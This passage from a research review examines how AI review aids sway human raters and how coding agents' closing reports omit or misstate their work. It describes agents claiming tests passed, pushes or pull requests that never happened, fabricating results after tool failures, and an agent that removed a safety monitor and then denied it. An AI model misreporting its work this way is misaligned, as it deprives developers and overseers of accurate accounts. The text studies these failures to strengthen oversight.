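Software can't easily make up for the loss by choosing between the person's answer and the model's. A perfect selector choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of the unaided committees would have been right on 78.0% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

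The paper describes its comparisons between conditions as observational. The data for the conditions came from separate online studies, and the records don't establish that raters were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. The two aids also came from different models, so the results can't show which format is better. "Wrong" refers to the model's standalone answer, not to the advice a particular rater saw. On two factual datasets, the standalone models could search the web, but the aids were produced without search. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these datasets, which may be due more to the lack of search than to the format.

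Still, differences between groups of raters are unlikely to explain the whole loss. Corrections fell sharply with both aids, and Jain and colleagues also found that people did worse on the assistant's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

### Unsafe plans and pre-filled answers

In the robot tasks, committees missed more of the detailed unsafe plans when they had either review aid. They judged 89.7% of these plans correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the raters had apparently become more willing to approve plans of either kind.

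Before they saw any advice, people were better than Sonnet at refusing unsafe tasks. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, unaided committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the committees accepted. Only 11 people supplied the unaided judgements for the robot dataset, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for subtasks, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the committees' advantage.

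Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem, because raters rarely chose the right one. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one 11% of the time in a dataset about deception and 16% of the time in one about which of two replies a user preferred. Picking at random would have worked better. The raters couldn't see the ranking, so either the reasons persuaded them or the wrong answer was one that both people and the model tend to choose.

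In one deception item, an assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that verdict, but also the counterargument that the assistant had truthfully said it didn't know the user's gender. Two of the three raters who saw the list decided there was no deception.

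The subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the model's confidence was low. But in a dataset of cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly approving its work. For one pair of replies, Gemini had also pre-filled the judgement of which reply was better overall. All three raters who saw the pre-filled answers agreed with its choice, whereas all three unaided raters had chosen the other reply, which the user had preferred.

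Splitting a task can also mislead people when the model's conclusion is right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini reached the correct name, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater built on a different pre-filled fact, and they ended up with three different wrong directors. The researchers chose several of these examples because the aids had a large effect, so the examples illustrate how raters can go wrong but not how often.

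### Adjusting the aid to the user's trust

An aid that encourages acceptance may help someone who is too sceptical and harm someone who is too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested changing the aid as a person's trust changed. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

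The researchers counted only cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. They defined over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they rejected. Trust predicted both. Doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

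In the adjusted version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The test used a small Llama model and 60 people answering school science questions.

| Measure | No adjustment | Aid adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

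The sum of the two rates, across all the moments of low or high trust, fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so people had become better at deciding when to switch, not just more willing to accept answers. Experiments with a simulated AI, some of them with doctors, had similar results. Giving supporting reasons every time was less useful and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a message claiming that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance.

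This would be hard to reproduce in ordinary review. The participants reported their trust after every problem, knowing whether the AI had been right, and developers rarely get such feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. High trust may also be justified when the AI is much better at the task than the person.

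### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Everyone in the trust experiments answered first, so those experiments can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides a better test. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The paper calls these three designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick judgement and encourage analysis.

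| Condition | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse where the AI was right, at roughly 67% with cognitive forcing against 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites this loss as a reason the net benefit can vanish. The loss may be acceptable for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. Users may resist, though, because they rated lowest the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

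People who answer a question themselves before seeing AI advice don't necessarily use that advice well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions alone before seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with one of three safeguards, such as a disclaimer or highlighting of uncertain passages. The safeguards reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people grew more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice.

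How much time an aid adds depends mainly on how long the task takes without help. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions in overnight recordings, either with AI help from the start or by using the AI to check their finished marking. Checking afterwards gave more accurate counts of disruptions but took longer, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start. The main comparison used the same clinical standard that the AI was trained on, so it favours any method that brings people closer to the AI's answers.

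Another option is to withhold the recommendation. Benk and Miller compared an aid that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh hypotheses for themselves. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the second aid and 28.9 seconds with the first, but they were no more accurate and no better at telling the cases apart. They did judge more independently, in that their decision threshold stayed close to that of unaided people, whereas the recommendation shifted it.

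Reviewers in a hurry may lose some of that independence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found automation bias (deference to wrong AI advice) in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but did seem to make its effects worse.

A reviewer can form a first opinion about a photograph in seconds, but doing the same for a code change could mean writing the fix again. The developer could more quickly list the cases most likely to break before opening the AI's critique. That would at least make them think about task-specific risks, which many participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues never checked. It would help with the sales report only if the developer thought of the renewals, and these experiments didn't test whether writing such a list preserves detection as well as writing a full answer does.

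## How much of the work does an agent's own report convey?

Developers usually read a coding agent's closing message before the code change or any description attached to it. The agent writes that message, so it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that the action log is not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for both problems by comparing plans, logs and reports from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, although not every session had all three.

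### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command. Each session then gives up to three sequences: P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report. Take a very short session:

- Plan: read, write, run
- Log: read, read, write
- Report: read, write, run

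The agent read two files and edited one. It never ran anything, but it reported that it had.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even with other steps in between. |P| is the number of planned steps. The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

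Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim) / |L|

Each claim can match at most one action. Here "read" matches one of the two reads, "write" matches the edit and "run" matches nothing. That leaves one read unmatched, so omission is also 1/3. The false claim about the run doesn't affect the score, because omission measures only what the agent left out.

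For recoverability, a language model reads only the report and lists the actions it implies. The researchers compare that list with the log, ignoring order:

F1 = 2 × (actions that match) / (actions listed + actions logged)

If the model lists read, write and run, two of them match, and the score is 4/6, or 2/3.

Finally, the repair index measures whether the report resembles the plan more than the log:

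Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The example report matches the whole plan, but only two thirds of its steps match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value suggests that the agent described what it planned instead of what it did.

### Short reports on long sessions

On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of logged actions, and a model given only the report recovered about a fifth of what the agent had done (recoverability 0.20).

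These figures are less bad than they sound, because typical reports conveyed about as much of the log as their length allowed. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim refers to one action, a report of that length can refer to at most 7% of such a log. If the model also lists one action for each claim, the report's recoverability can't exceed about 0.13. The medians in the study were 5% and 0.14. The averages are higher because a few claims can cover much of a short session.

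A report that covered every action would be as long as the log and no easier to review. A developer checking the sales-report fix doesn't need to know that the agent opened the same file twice, but does need to know if it assumed that no order falls exactly on midnight. The omission rate counts both equally. The rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference far too small to help a reviewer.

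### Which omissions matter to a reviewer

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate 37 real problems in Python projects, write and test a fix for each, and assess the remaining risks. A language model then extracted facts about progress, failures, decisions and risks from the session records, left out the trivial ones and turned a sample of the rest into 4,799 questions. Another run of the model answered the same questions from different material.

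| Material available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when asked the questions directly. A developer could therefore have got most of the missing information by asking, but only if they knew what to ask. One agent, working on the web framework Django, found that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. The problem affected only certain custom setups, and the agent's progress reports didn't convey it, so a developer would have had no reason to ask about it.

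To check whether the reports omitted only trivia, the researchers used two models to label which of 200 questions mattered for supervision. On the 125 that both marked as relevant, the score was 55% with the reports and 91% with the full record. The gap was nearly as large for questions the models labelled important. No human supervisor took part, and a person might do better or worse with the same reports.

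Two human annotators judged that more than half of the missing information concerned things the agent had mentioned, but too vaguely. One report referred to a test using a fake database program but didn't explain that there were two test scripts or what each checked. Adding another brief mention of such facts made no difference. Adding supporting details raised scores by 19 points more, though the researchers chose those details while able to see the correct answers.

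The agents could have made their reports more informative without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores rose from 67% to 75%, but most of the gap remained.

### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. Diverging from the plan didn't predict whether developers would later change the code, so it wasn't a sign of poor work.

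The median repair index was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this trend follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the repair index can't be positive. More generally, the index can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|. In the example, this limit is 1/3 × 3/3 = 1/3, which is the value the report reached. The limit rises with divergence, so higher scores become possible.

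The trend remained when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove the limit. A better check would be to swap reports between sessions and see how much of the trend remains. Without that check, the result is weak evidence that agents understate their changes of plan, though a developer who has approved a plan still has good reason to check whether the agent followed it.

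### Claims with nothing behind them

Besides omissions, the researchers checked for claims of things that didn't happen. They read 99 claims alongside the matching logs and decided whether any logged action supported each one. Four of the claims appear below. "PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.

| Claim in the report | Actions in the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
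| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and a status check, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspections of an automated build, but no command to create a pull request | No |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | A command that posts a review comment | Yes |

An unsupported claim can still be true. The tests in the first session might well have passed if the agent had run them. But a developer would reasonably take "all tests pass" to mean that the agent had run them, and so might skip running them.

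The hand-coding was meant to validate a language model that had judged the roughly half of the study's claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model failed this check, judging 67% of the sampled claims supported when the human coder accepted only 36%. They agreed on 56% of claims, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted the agent's claim and the human coder did not.

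Because of this failure, the study can't be used to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims. The pipeline produced a figure of 35%, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it. The hand-coded sample can't provide an estimate either, because it included only claims that the rules couldn't settle. The results on omission are less affected, since a lenient model would match too many actions to claims and so undercount omissions.

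*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate from the same collection. One researcher annotated 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request used. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes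 of recorded agent activity.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, a figure that excludes false claims users overlooked. Of all the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3%. Such episodes became less frequent overall between early 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share.

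Reviewers have more reason to doubt a report of success than an admission of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

Agents also make false claims of success outside programming. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents in simulated customer service claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole difference. Even the best AI judge of the transcripts didn't help much, partly because confident closing messages misled it. Given one false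 success and one real one, it would have told them apart only about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

### When a tool fails and the agent carries on

An agent can also give a false report because it hasn't detected that one of its tools failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made a tool fail in each run. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer in 46%, and admitted failure or gave no result in 37%. In the remaining 17%, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, which the researchers call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the agent.

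| Type of failure | Right answer | Fabrication | Admitted failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| System refuses permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database is locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is slightly misleading here, because the agent invented nothing and its arithmetic was correct. Like Wu's assistant, which turned error messages into a story about Hugging Face, the agent treated faulty input as good information.

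A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers made the same tool fail at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it returned a clear refusal.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar difference with other agents and tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of cases where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% where it returned a plausible wrong value and 27% where it had worked. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no detectable difference.

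Asking for honesty has limits for the same reason. An agent can't report that half the rows are missing if it doesn't know they are. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent missing values, fabrication fell from 17% to 14% overall but didn't fall for partial data.

The researchers had more success when they combined a second, stronger model that monitored for problems with code that compared the agent's answer with the tools' outputs. This cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tool returned only partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%, because $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows returned. To catch that error, a reviewer would need to know how many rows the agent had read and how many there should have been.

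### Linking claims to evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified 63% of the claims in their reports as claims of action and 32% as claims of outcome. The two kinds need different evidence. A reviewer can confirm a claim of action, such as "I edited the date range", from the log entry for the edit. That entry isn't enough to confirm a claim of outcome, such as "The missing orders are back", because the edit might not have worked. The agent or the developer has to check the result, and the claim should link to that check.

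The check must also match the claim. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository could have linked "I pushed a branch" to a real log entry, but it needed to look at the pull request to justify "Done". A health check supports a claim about a website only if it tested the version the agent had just deployed.

The other 5% were claims about what the agent had not done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor while copying code and then wrongly denied it. No single log entry can confirm a denial, so a reviewer has to search the whole log for an action that contradicts it.

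The following table applies this to the sales-report fix, with two more claims added to the agent's original message.

| Claim | Type | Evidence to link | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I changed the end of the date range." | Action | The logged edit | The new range |
| "All tests pass." | Outcome | A full test run after the last edit | Anything the tests don't cover |
| "The missing orders are back." | Outcome | A comparison of the new report with the order database | Other orders in the report |
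| "I didn't touch the live database." | Non-action | The complete log | Hidden effects of a script the agent ran |

Software can make some of these links automatically. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's session records while the agent works. A language model groups the records and connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that seem to support it. A reviewer can then follow the links from a claim back to the original tool call or test result.

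Kim and colleagues demonstrated their system on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to a Python library and passed its tests. It then checked how similar functions handled missing inputs, corrected its own function and ran another test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing run, but the system's links showed which test had covered which behaviour. The model that makes these links can get them wrong, so the system keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the system helps reviewers find more errors.

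Software can also flag doubtful claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the session record, guided by the types of false claim they had found. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample and 2% of the faithful ones. The same underlying model flagged 60% and 4% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. These results depend on the researchers' own annotations, and the researchers haven't tested whether the flags improve developers' decisions.

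Even a perfect detector of this kind would pass the original message about the sales report, because both of its claims were true and the agent had made no claim about subscription renewals.

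## How do agent-written descriptions affect code review?

When an agent's work needs approval from others on a project, it usually reaches them as a pull request. Its page shows the code change, automated test results and a description with a title and some text. Agents often write the description as well as the code. Reviewers can comment on individual lines, ask for changes or approve. Someone with authority over the project then merges the change or closes the request without merging it.

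Pull requests are useful for studying this question because the reviewer sees the output, the test results and the agent's account on one page, and the hosting site records the decision. Researchers can compare thousands of descriptions with the code and with what happened next. But they can't calculate how often reviewers catch defects, because nobody has marked which changes were faulty, and a merged change may contain a defect that everyone missed.

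### Merging without review

A merge doesn't show that a person reviewed the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests to popular GitHub projects, taken from AIDev, a public collection that several of the studies below also use. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%, and 28% of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check.

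In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind, so these figures don't show that people are especially careless with agents' work. A developer may also read a change and merge it without commenting.

Practice has also changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found, in a different collection, that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests. However, for 40% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

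### How developers read agents' work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they did most of their checking after the agent had finished. The developers rarely watched it work, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Some read every line of the result, but many took shortcuts. They relied on the plan, treated passing tests as a guarantee, skimmed summaries and lists of functions, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature because the lines "looked legit", though it was written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

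Another developer said that a quick look at the agent's closing summary was enough to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That check can reveal a mismatch between the work and the agent's account of it, but not a mistake that appears in both.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to monitor. In a later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer tasks may explain some of the difference, and respondents may also have counted an occasional glance as watching.

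In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers as an agent wrote a script to copy data between spreadsheets. The engineers put the most effort into the planning stage, when three read the plan closely. Their attention dropped once the agent began producing long stretches of text, and two looked away from the screen. At the end, they mainly checked whether the new spreadsheet was right. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably summarise the first.

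Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, and a reviewer can judge a script well without counting its functions. Checking the spreadsheet was sensible, and one engineer found and corrected an inconsistency that way. But a correct spreadsheet shows only that the script worked on those files.

A much larger study suggests that agents have made descriptions fuller without making code changes easier to understand. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. About 240 to 320 people answered each question about how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

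| Experience during review | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |

The first two rows can both be true because an agent can easily add background to a description, while the person who submits the change may never have read the code. When reviewers asked authors about a choice, the authors sometimes said the AI had made it and they had left it unchanged. Larger changes probably also account for some of the extra time, since 60% of respondents saw oversized changes more often and 13% saw them less often. Among those who used AI for reviewing, 79% used it to understand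 pull requests, so many reviewers now read a second AI-written account of the same code.

Experience with agents may also affect how closely people review their work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, when they also left 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

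Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers had got used to approving. The fall in comments is only limited evidence for this, because better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The result is compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, since people could review more of the agents' work while approving it more readily.

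### When the description doesn't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each one a similarity score from 0 to 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. Files measures whether the agent changed the types of file that the description mentions, such as tests. Task measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch.

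If the agent that fixed the sales report had written that it added tests but had changed no test files, its description would score 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6 with full marks for scope and task, just low enough to count. Its actual claim, that it had restored the missing orders, would probably pass because the formula doesn't assess whether the code works.

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, which is probably an undercount. The researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that the score found 23 of the 42 with a clear mismatch. It also flagged 8 without one. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in a far higher share of reports, 37%, but much of what they counted would not affect this score.

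Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. The most common kind, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. Reviewers can find the first kind by looking for each described change in the code, but to find an omission they have to start from the code and check whether the description covers it. Readers of a model's reasoning similarly have to start from the rules to notice a skipped step.

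Projects accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted high-mismatch pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted ones.

Most of the gap in acceptance comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests. Projects merged only 8 of those 234. Across the other four agents, the published figures give an acceptance rate of about 62% for high-mismatch pull requests and 82% for the rest, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

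Most of Copilot's mismatches were descriptions of changes it hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains code changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their advice suggests that some of these pull requests described work the agent intended to do but never finished. A maintainer would close such a request however good its description, because there would be nothing to merge.

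The difference in merge times was statistically significant for only one agent, OpenAI's Codex (38.6 hours against 5.7). Gong and colleagues describe the additional 40 hours as wasted, but a pull request can wait for days without anyone reading it. The high-mismatch requests received fewer reviews and comments, so there is no sign that people spent longer examining them.

### Structured descriptions and faster decisions

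An accurate description can still be hard to use. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions written by the same five agents on features such as length, headings, lists and polite phrases. It reports that more structured descriptions were associated with faster reviewer responses and faster decisions.

However, the comparison was between agents, and only Codex often used headings and lists. The table shows Watanabe and colleagues' results beside the mismatch rates that Gong and colleagues found in a smaller selection from the same collection.

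| Agent | High mismatch | Merged | Median time to merge or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | 0.4% | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

The median decision time for Codex pull requests is about a minute. A reviewer could hardly read a description in that time, let alone check the code against it. Many of these decisions probably came from developers who had asked for the change, had already seen it elsewhere and merged it as soon as the pull request was opened. Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to approve.

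Among the other agents, better descriptions did not consistently go with higher acceptance. Cursor ranked second for both merge rate and speed, although it wrote mostly plain text and had the second-highest mismatch rate. Devin had the lowest mismatch rate, but projects merged little more than half of its pull requests.

Neither study shows that descriptions cause acceptance. Both are observational, as the papers acknowledge, and neither varied the description while keeping the code the same. An agent that misunderstands a task may write bad code and a bad description, and maintainers may then reject the code on its merits. An easy task can also lead to both a small, correct change and a clear description. Gong and colleagues found that the association remained after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they couldn't control for whether the code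 was correct or finished.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers say that an explanation is rarely enough. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching sets of questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
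| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly because of the explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Wants a summary of which parts AI generated and which a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wants a statement that the author can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for explanations. Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on them. For AI-written changes, understanding the purpose from the description ranked about one place lower on average, and running the code ranked about one place higher.

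Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-written code (65% against 52%) but less likely to treat them as sufficient grounds for approval. This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because reviewers can use them to investigate the code even when a pass isn't enough to justify approval.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, uses the same survey to examine what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, and a responsive person who would take responsibility after the merge. Some of this can go in a description, but the agent can't supply all of it. For example, a statement that someone understands the code is useful only if that person can answer questions about it.

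People may not apply these stated standards when they have a queue of reviews to clear. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers who want to reason through every critical case may still fail to do so on a long and difficult change.

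### Mild reactions to redundant code

Agents sometimes write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. Both copies may work, but a developer who later fixes a bug in one can easily miss the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how similar new functions were to existing ones in 617 pull requests to one Python project. They used a model to represent each function as a list of numbers, compared every new function with the existing ones, and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. Pull requests that add more functions have more chances to score highly, because only the closest match counts.

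The researchers then used software to classify the emotions in review comments across a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible code lowers reviewers' vigilance, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

Tone is weak evidence of that. A reviewer can point out a duplicate politely, and has little reason to be angry with an agent. Duma and colleagues found that many comments on agents' work are instructions to the agent. Software would probably label an instruction such as "fix the failing test" as neutral. The study didn't check whether reviewers had commented on the redundant functions. Some reviewers do notice the problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 39% of respondents said they saw reimplemented functions more often than before,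 and 26% said less often.

The explanation is still plausible because the existing function is normally outside the changed lines, and an agent that didn't know about it wouldn't mention it in the description. A reviewer would have to remember the function or search for it.

### Less effort, less vigilance or both

A clear description of what a change is for and where to look could save reviewers effort. It could also make them less vigilant, because they might accept the agent's view of which parts matter. Both effects could occur in the same review, and merge rates can't separate them, since helpful and misleading descriptions could each speed up approval.

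The closest experimental evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested a clearer display of an agent's web searches. People missed just as many errors with it, but were more confident about the ones they missed. The study had only 12 participants and used a different kind of task, so it can't settle the question for code. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of how the evidence shown with AI-written changes affects defect detection, confidence and review time.

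Such an experiment could start with a set of real agent changes, each in two versions, one sound and one with a silent defect. Reviewers would see each change once, with no description, a short plain one, or a structured one with headings and reasons, chosen at random. Both descriptions would have to be accurate and contain the same facts, so that any difference in their effects came from presentation. About half the defects should be in code that the descriptions discuss. Reviewers would approve or reject each change, name any fault they found and rate their confidence.

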